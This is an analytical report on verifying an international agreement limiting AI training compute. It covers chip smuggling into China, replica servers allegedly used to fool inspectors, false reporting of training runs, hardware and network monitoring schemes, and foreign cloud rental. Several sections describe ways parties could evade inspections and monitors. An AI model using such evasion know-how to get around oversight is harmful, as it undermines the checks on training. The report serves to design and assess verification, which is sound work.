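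Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't show where it is now. If one party kept 0.5 percent of the world's chips off the register, it would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in four months. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the register could miss no more than about one chip in 200,000.

Verifiers could compare each party's declaration with the sales records of chip and server makers. This would work best for a party that buys its chips abroad, since a government could pressure its own manufacturers to alter their records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if verifiers could account for every new chip, they would need to search for old ones only once. A hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, and the cheater would have to find another way to replace them.

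### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

The best evidence on chip diversion comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The report comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which modeled two smuggling pathways. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, a working cloud company acts as a front, buys large numbers directly from server makers and re-exports some of them. CNAS chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number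 of fronts and the size of their orders, and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers this data unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The overall estimate combines two others. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts from public allegations of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduces them to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then scales them up for undiscovered cases. The second, with a median of 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume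 each one probably handles.

Most of the uncertainty in the first estimate comes from scaling up for undiscovered cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble smuggling much. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI thinks it possible that none of the other 50,000 reached China.

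An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, but the three estimates are not independent. The analyst extended the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. The estimates still show that smuggling is large compared with the limits in proposed agreements. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 40 days if someone gathered them into one cluster. But the chips are spread among many buyers. One Chinese vendor told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

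### The largest prosecutions

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes how a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, claimed to be their final user, and sent servers on to China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth as having gone to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion purchase to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which could have performed 10^27 FLOP in less than three months if all of them had reached a single cluster.

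The other large cases also need care, because the headline figures count different things.

| Case | Alleged value | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Servers bought by the front company |
| Greg Lui, October 2026 | Over $300 million | Servers smuggled to China |
| Thai front companies, March 2026 | $170 million | 750 servers that the defendants tried to order |
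| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million | Chips exported, including failed attempts |

The Lui figure comes from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), and the last two figures come from a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Most of these are still allegations. In the Super Micro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant remains at large.

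The defendants allegedly got through inspections by using non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. They filled a warehouse with the replicas before the manufacturer's compliance team visited in August 2025, and the team recorded 2,107 servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the defendants put serial-number stickers on some of the same replicas.

Inspectors who check chips at random normally assume they will recognize a missing one. If they recognize a replica only with probability q, their chance of catching the cheater falls to

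1 − (1 − qM/N)^n,

where M of N chips are missing and the inspectors check n of them. If 1,000 of 100,000 are missing, lowering q from 1 to one half raises the number of checks needed for a 90 percent chance of detection from about 230 to about 460. When q is zero, no number of checks is enough. In this case, inspectors could have exposed the replicas by asking for the servers to be switched on and given a calculation to do.

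The known schemes also left traces in business records. One front was a Florida real estate company that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a property deal. In another case, firms in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for shipments that supposedly belonged to buyers elsewhere. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case had nowhere to use all the servers it was buying. Banks and chip makers could look for such mismatches, but insiders may help the smugglers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 advanced servers. EconoTimes adds that 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

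The Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and charges followed some 29 months later. Officials had become suspicious before then and put a hold on some shipments, but a party to an agreement could finish a banned training run in much less than 29 months.

### Why cheating on an agreement would be different

American export controls rely on the US government to stop chips that the Chinese government is glad to receive. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them openly. An agreement would oblige both governments to act against unregistered clusters, and inspectors could visit the sites where the chips are supposed to be. House members quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP say that American officials must currently get permission before checking on chipmaking equipment in China, that this can take weeks or months, and that Chinese security personnel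 then escort them.

The United States also spends little on enforcement compared with the size of the smuggling trade. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce export controls. Governments that feared superintelligence would presumably spend more, so private smugglers would probably find an agreement harder to evade than today's controls.

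A cheating government might find it easier to divert chips than smugglers do. It could divert its own chips without crossing a border or inventing a buyer, and its own officials would keep the customs records. This matters especially for the United States, because five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing. Almost all the smuggling evidence concerns chips entering China, so we can infer very little from it about how well anyone could detect American cheating. A state program would also not need to advertise, so researchers could not estimate its size by counting dealers, as they can with smuggling.

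The export cases provide no evidence on false scrapping either. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 5 percent of a party's chips failed each year. If the party had a million chips and reported that 6 percent had failed, it would gain 10,000 unrecorded chips a year, and inspectors might attribute the difference to bad luck. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts until the technical body certifies its destruction. This rule would close the gap as long as inspectors check the remains for real silicon, which is necessary because the replicas were so convincing. The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, which would let inspectors count chips before and after a journey.

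### Could a party build a secret chip factory?

The largest known leak from chip manufacturing involved a declared factory with a dishonest customer. In October 2024 researchers examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made a key part of it, although American rules had barred Huawei from TSMC's factories since 2020. The House Select Committee on the CCP says TSMC had by then made nearly three million of these parts, called dies, for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. American officials estimated that Huawei itself could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, though one processor may contain several dies.

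A secret factory wouldn't have to deceive TSMC, but it would need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits. The Dutch and American governments have kept these machines out of China since 2019, and the House committee says China still can't make 5-nanometer chips at scale. A factory also needs equipment to etch, deposit and inspect each layer, and its suppliers must keep providing parts, software updates and engineers. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging require further specialized plants. A cheater would have to hide all of this, whereas a secret data center needs only finished chips, power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

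Memory appears to limit China's AI chip production more than logic chips do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all that capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. But the House committee cites estimates that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only about 275,000 Ascend 910C processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei not to catch up with Nvidia this decade, even if its plans succeed and Chinese memory makers meet their targets.

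But a cheater may not need to catch up. Iraq chose an outdated method of enriching uranium because it could get the equipment, and a party to an AI agreement might accept inferior chips for the same reason. China bought 70 percent of the older type of lithography machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese factories were upgrading these machines with second-hand parts to make 7-nanometer chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own factories and that export controls do not cover all of them. Verifiers who tracked only EUV machines would miss the older ones.

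A known factory that underreports its output seems a more realistic threat than a secret one. One percent of SMIC's potential production would be at least 100,000 dies a year. Even 0.1 percent of the 275,000 processors would probably be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP within three months. Inspectors could compare the number of wafers entering a factory with the dies, memory and finished processors coming out of later plants, so a cheater would have to falsify several sets of records consistently. Inspectors would also need to count stockpiled parts at the start. According to the House committee, every known examination of a Huawei AI chip has found stockpiled foreign components.

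Koopmanschap and Barten note that governments could halt production altogether if suspicions remained, because so few plants are involved. They expect secret factories to become more feasible if a violation requires fewer or simpler chips. But those factories would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first.

### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

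Verifiers could register every new chip and require its owner to confirm its location periodically. CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets owners abroad prove their chips are not in China. The United States could make such proof a condition of export licenses. Even partial use would show which chips had gone missing and who had sold them.

An AI agreement would need more precise chip locations than export controls do. If a chip replies to a signal within a thousandth of a second, it is within about 150 kilometers. That can show it has not gone to a distant country, but its owner could still have moved it to an undeclared building across town. Placing the chip within one kilometer would require a reply in under seven millionths of a second, and ordinary network delays are usually much longer. Inspectors would therefore need a timing station at or very near each site.

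A chip that stops responding to location checks may be broken, unplugged or stolen. Verifiers would need to decide how long to wait before inspecting, and too short a wait would produce many false alarms. Older chips may not support location checks, and verifiers would not know to look for a chip that was never registered.

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the bill would allow inspections, company attestations or location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately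 told him that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits as the only mechanism and take up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice because owners could otherwise prepare for them. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared their replicas just before the inspectors arrived, which supports her argument.

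By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the bill, though lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The Commerce Department has meanwhile moved to restrict chip exports to some of the transit countries. According to EconoTimes, it announced in November that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

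The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips sent abroad. China could hardly accept it as a way to verify an agreement, because most American-owned chips could stay in the United States without anyone tracking them.

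## Could a party cheat inside its declared data centers?

A party that already has plenty of declared chips could cheat without hiding a building or diverting anything, by using those chips for banned work and reporting that they did something else. Satellites and customs records would show nothing unusual, and inspectors who counted the chips would find them all in place. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as things verifiers can measure, but these describe a data center's capabilities. To catch a false report, verifiers need evidence of which computations it has run.

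### Kinds of false report

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), auditors must confirm both that the computing they can see went to the claimed uses and that there is no other computing out of their sight. A party could therefore cheat by misdescribing the visible work or by adding chips that the auditors do not know about.

| False report | Evidence that would contradict it |
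|---|---|
| A training run declared smaller than it was | Chip logs with more hours of work than the declared run needs |
| A large run declared as several small ones | A run that starts from the finished parameters of another |
| Training declared as serving users | Recorded work that the declared model does not reproduce |
| Banned research declared as permitted research | The code, data and results, read by a specialist |
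| Undeclared chips in a declared building | A physical count, or more power use than the declared chips explain |

Each of these methods involves a false statement, unlike exploiting a loophole in a definition. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, for example, a developer might train one model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and declare four unrelated models of 7.5 × 10^23 each. Each declared run would be legal, and the declared total of chip-hours would be correct.

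Serving users, or inference, provides a different kind of cover because an agreement would probably allow a lot of it. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes the worry that owners who are allowed to run certain models will secretly train more powerful ones. It also mentions that a large amount of permitted inference might produce very good training data for another model. The party could then report every answer honestly and still use the answers in a forbidden project.

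In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) writes that verifiers could either try to show that the monitored chips only run permitted models or check that training stays within agreed limits. Checking training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need such checks because it permits approved training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

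### A record inside every chip

An early design for checking training comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). He assumes that the owner of the chips may be a government with skilled hackers, which will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. His scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware, the software built into it, pauses the work and copies the model parameters in the chip's memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it.
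2. The chip calculates a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone had altered the data. It stores the hash where the owner cannot change it, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The owner keeps the snapshot itself.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model received them, and copies of the whole model saved along the way, called checkpoints. The inspectors receive only hashes of these.
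4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each snapshot, the developer must produce a transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, rerun the training between them, and compare the result with the recorded one.
6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors use it to check the size of the run, the data and anything else the agreement limits.

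The scheme relies on training being nearly deterministic. The millions of parameters in a snapshot result from one sequence of data and settings, and Shavit thinks it plausible that a cheater would find it very hard to invent another legitimate sequence that produces the same snapshot. Inspectors rerun only parts of the training because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run. They accept an approximate match because small hardware errors make even two honest repetitions produce different results.

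Developers would not want foreign inspectors to see their data and models, so Shavit would do the rerunning on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The inspectors would learn whether the transcript matched its hashes and passed the tests without seeing the transcript itself.

To stop a developer from declaring one long training run as several short ones, Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters, generated by a known method from a short starting number. Inspectors could repeat that calculation, and a supposedly new run that began with an already trained model would fail the check.

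The fifth step has no proven method yet, and Shavit leaves finding a secure one as an open problem. He borrowed the step from research on proof of learning, which lets developers show that they trained a model themselves. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original version of proof of learning, and a state might also spend more on faking a transcript than it spent on the training. Shavit notes that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheater would not know which tests a fake had to pass.

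He also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing unrelated work, such as modeling the climate. Until someone solves this, some chips would have to be exempt from the logging, and the scheme would cover only the chips that their owner lets inspectors monitor. A government that wanted to cheat would have reason to ask for many exemptions.

### How many records must inspectors check?

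Inspectors can sample records in the same way as chips. If a fraction x of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − x)^n.

If 1 percent of a site's records are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. This holds whether the site has a hundred thousand records or a billion. If only 0.1 percent are false, inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same chance, and if 0.01 percent are false, they need 30,000.

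The limit in the agreement largely determines how small a fraction of a site's computing a banned run can take up. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A banned run of 10^27 FLOP would take up almost a third of this, so eight random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding part of it. A banned run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.03 percent, and inspectors would need roughly 9,500 checks for the same chance. Both figures hold only if each record covers the same amount of computing and inspectors always recognize a false one.

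Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that took part in a run but happened to take no snapshot. When the run lasts as long as the time between inspections, the number of chips to inspect is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − k(1 − e^(−fT))),

where p is the desired probability of detection, k is the share of the owner's chips that the run occupies, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T is the length of the run in days. Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP. To train it in 30 days, a party would need about 990 H100s, or 1 percent of a stock of 100,000. With one snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips would have taken at least one by the end. Inspectors would have to examine about 244 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of finding the run.

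Shavit gives yearly totals for runs of different sizes, all with a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column matters because a government could order several companies to contribute a few chips each to one secret run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from it. He estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would take about 232 inspectors, if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate assumes a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, more than the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts now.

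By the same formula, detecting a run of 10^24 FLOP among 20 million H100-equivalents would require about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors. That would be a large inspectorate, though perhaps not an unreasonable one for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic. A snapshot from the early part of a run shows only a permitted amount of training, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the chosen threshold. Inspectors could set the threshold at half the legal limit, but this would double the number of inspections.

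### When random checks work

Random checks are reliable only if the owner fixes the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. Hashes achieve this for snapshots. Shavit suggests that developers also submit a hash of their settings and training data at the start of each run. Nobody knows then when a snapshot will occur or what it will contain, so a cheater could not prepare a false history that leads to it. This is harder for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data is created during training. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023, so this gap has become more serious.

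The measurements must also be protected from tampering, which current chips do little to prevent. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. Anyone who controls the computer it is attached to can reset, forge or suppress its activity counters. Some processors have protected areas meant to keep out even the machine's owner, but researchers have repeatedly broken into them. The first two steps of Shavit's scheme would therefore need new security features on many existing chips, and he warned that some older ones might be impossible to upgrade.

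Shavit did not expect better chips to be enough, because a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. He relied on inspectors, who could examine the chip closely and find the damage that most such attacks leave. Inspectors would also have to rule out replicas like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

Inspectors need a complete list of the chips, because random checks cannot find undeclared ones. If a site with 100,000 declared chips contained another 1,000, its power use would rise by only about 1 percent, which could easily pass for ordinary variation, so inspectors have to walk through the building and count the chips. This is much less work than finding an unknown site, and they can return without warning.

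### Watching the cables instead of the chips

Because trustworthy chips may take years to arrive, later designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments install simple hardware, used only for verification, in each data center. They would also build a separate data center, with equipment and software that both sides had checked, where they could analyze confidential records without revealing them. This data center would do much the same job as Shavit's trusted cluster.

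Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For instance, they assumed that dispersed training would soon lose almost no efficiency, so small data centers would need monitoring too. They judged that nobody could verify rules on data center computing if an agreement took effect immediately, but that verification would be possible after five years of serious effort. This is an expert assessment of a plan whose two parts do not exist yet.

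*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya at MIRI, gives a more detailed plan of this type. It proposes a system that governments could add to existing data centers within weeks or months. Network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, would calculate hashes of everything that passes between the servers. The taps would give only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner stored the traffic itself.

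The verifier could later pick some of the hashes at random and demand the traffic behind them. The owner would load that traffic onto a set of isolated computers, which would rerun the declared work and compare the results with the recorded traffic. If the owner had claimed to be running a permitted model for users but had been training another model, the two would not match. The isolated computers would release only an answer in a format that both sides had agreed on.

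Neither government would have to trust the other's chips, because several devices from different supply chains would calculate the same hashes. If one tap were rigged, its hashes would not match the others. But the plan would work only if guards or cameras watched who entered the data center and what equipment they touched, and inspectors checked the cabling. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

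Cankaya doubts that it is enough to verify totals, such as the FLOP used in training or the share of computing spent on inference. He wants evidence of every forward pass, the calculation that turns a model's input into an output, because this would let verifiers check almost any rule. He also asks readers whether this is too ambitious. It may well be for an agreement that only limits the size of training runs, and a party would have more secrets to protect.

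False alarms are a serious problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If hardware errors caused one in 100,000 honest checks to fail, a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms daily. A cheater could then dismiss a real violation as another malfunction, while a government that treated every alarm as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya suggests testing the system to learn what normally goes wrong and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, but no one has written the procedure for them.

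Verifiers do not need to catch every violation if the punishment is severe. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography, that cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

If the penalty for being caught were 20 times what a party hoped to gain, even a detection probability slightly above 5 percent should deter it. But a party that already planned to withdraw from the agreement would have much less to lose, and perhaps no practical amount of sampling would deter it. A state could also practice on a copy of the monitoring system at home, although it would still have to get past every layer of the real one each time it cheated.

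### What researchers have tested

Some parts of these systems now exist. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to detect secret training from the electric current a chip draws. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a wire and senses changes in the current. He then fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of cheating.

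The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short periods in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of honest work.

These are good results for such a simple sensor. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, the inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could probably ignore most of these, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once for days. Kimpson also chose the five disguises himself, and a government with more time and money might think of others. Because the monitor is meant to flag all training, it is better suited to a site where training is banned than to one where a party may train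 up to a limit.

Kimpson's monitor, like any method that compares work with a reference, depends on the reference being honest. If the operator leaves idling out of the reference recording, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, which makes the mistake obvious. But if the recording includes forbidden training, the monitor may miss that training later and show no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and know what the chip was doing at the time.

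Cryptographers are working on a way to check inference without rerunning it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. A company commits to a particular model and can then prove mathematically that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs for large training runs because they were far too inefficient, and FlashProve, which concerns inference, does not change that. A proof about one response also does not cover chips that produced no response, so verifiers would still need to account for all the computing at the site.

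Nobody has yet shown a complete system working in a large data center against an opponent who is trying to deceive it. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools are not ready to deploy. He is not an expert, but his view fits the evidence from Kimpson, Cankaya and Harack and colleagues. He expects that governments pausing training now would probably have to close their data centers and verify the pause with inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let them switch the data centers back on. On this view, an agreement is still possible without good monitoring, but much more expensive.

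### Audited accounts of computing

Companies could start reporting how they use their chips before any of this hardware is ready. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of their computing, perhaps every two weeks. They want companies to move chips to other work, such as serving customers or safety research, to slow research that makes AI more capable. The proposal is meant for companies, but a government that joined an international agreement could require the same accounts.

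Each company would log all of its computing work, including the chip type, the hours used, the person or program responsible, and the model or data involved. It would convert the hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into categories. In one hypothetical example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing on research and development that improves capabilities and 19 percent on serving customers. An independent auditor would then check the published figures.

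Classifying research is the hardest part to verify. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that this is hard to define precisely. A company under pressure to meet a target would have reason to classify doubtful projects in its own favor, and could do so without anyone lying outright. Dean and Larsen worry about this, and about the use of outside computing that does not appear in the accounts, more than about most other kinds of cheating.

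The basic version includes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen in proportion to the computing they use. If a tenth of that computing was mislabeled, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only a hundredth was mislabeled, the chance would be 26 percent. Someone would also have to recognize from the project's description that it was mislabeled.

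Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, but no company has tested this. In the post announcing the proposal, they say that they published quickly because the matter is urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

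Another recommendation is to publish the accounts in a form that carries legal liability, such as financial disclosures, so that executives have a reason to check the figures themselves. Legal liability would do little if the government had ordered the false report, because its own courts and regulators would be unlikely to punish anyone. In that case, foreign inspectors would have to audit the accounts.

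Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. Suppose the figure means 6 percent of all a company's computing. Under the 15 percent cap on capabilities research that Dean and Larsen discuss, a company that reported 15 percent might then be using 21 percent. It would exceed the cap by two-fifths but still do far less of this research than the company in their example. A 6 percent error matters much more for a limit on individual training runs. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, and 6 percent of these could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 39 days, or 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour.

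## Could a party use rented computing in other countries?

A company can account for every chip it owns and still train a banned model on someone else's chips. Cloud companies rent out computing by the hour, and customers control the machines over the internet, so the user, the owner and the chips may be in three different countries. If a party rented a cluster abroad, inspectors could visit every data center on its territory and find nothing wrong.

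Internet traffic would reveal little. A finished model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up about 2 terabytes, and a one-gigabit business line can carry that in four and a half hours. Chip location checks would not help, because the chips would be where their owner had reported them. The best evidence would be the provider's contracts, bills and usage records.

A party could rent computing in four ways, and could combine them:

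- **Openly.** A company or its foreign subsidiary signs the contract in its own name and relies on the rules not covering it, or on nobody asking.
- **Through an intermediary.** A reseller or shell company signs, and the provider may not know who will use the chips.
- **From several providers.** The customer splits the work so that no single order looks large enough to report.
- **In a state outside the agreement.** The data center has no duty to register its chips or admit inspectors.

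### What Chinese companies have rented

Most of the evidence again comes from American export controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the committee, these companies train their most advanced models abroad on American chips and use Chinese chips mostly for less demanding work, such as answering users' requests. Alibaba reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers.

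The committee does not estimate the total computing involved, but it describes one very large case. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of Aolani's hardware before the deal. Each B200 is equivalent to roughly 2.25 H100s, so the cluster would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in less than five months, so a single rental contract could exceed even the highest limits in the proposed agreements.

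The Chinese military has also sought computing time from suppliers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request from a military unit for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. The request does not show whether the unit got access to the chips or where they were located. Most of the military requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to install on the buyer's premises, while several were for cloud access.

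This evidence shows that large-scale rental is practical, but we can infer little from it about how easily verifiers would detect rentals, because renting was mostly legal and the companies had little reason to hide it. Even so, the US government knew surprisingly little about it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that an American agency was still mapping these legal rentals in August 2026, almost four years after the chip controls began. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that drew attention to the rentals.

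### What was legal

American export law treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. It said so again in 2014, according to a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore own Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

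Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to 황's Korean news report *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (2026). Some AI training for military or intelligence purposes also required one. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia might thus need a license to receive chips that it could rent from another company there without one. The legality of earlier rentals is not entirely settled, because BIS made claims about it in November 2026 that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

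An AI agreement would repeat this mistake if it limited only the chips on each party's territory, because a party could then rent computing abroad without violating the agreement. To prevent this, negotiators would have to count computing toward the party whose companies or agencies use it, wherever the chips are.

### What a provider can see

Several companies may be involved in one rental, and each sees a different part of it. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips Nvidia could not find, is one of many "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity from the data center company DayOne. That could support about 18,000 H100-equivalents, at about a kilowatt each. DayOne would know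 how much power Speedmatrix used, but not necessarily whose work was running on the chips.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The tenant, its power use and equipment deliveries | Who rents the chips from the tenant |
| Cloud company | The account holder, payments, number of chips, hours and network traffic | Who is behind the account, and what the code does |
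| Reseller | Its own customer and that customer's orders | What the same customer rents elsewhere |

A cloud company can often guess that a customer is training a large model. Training keeps a fixed group of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, while a service for the public has many outside connections and usually gets busier at certain times of day. But the company cannot tell from these patterns whether a training run is permitted, because a weather model or a licensed AI model might look much the same. Customers also usually want their code and data kept private. To learn more, verifiers would need the kinds of workload checks designed for declared data centers.

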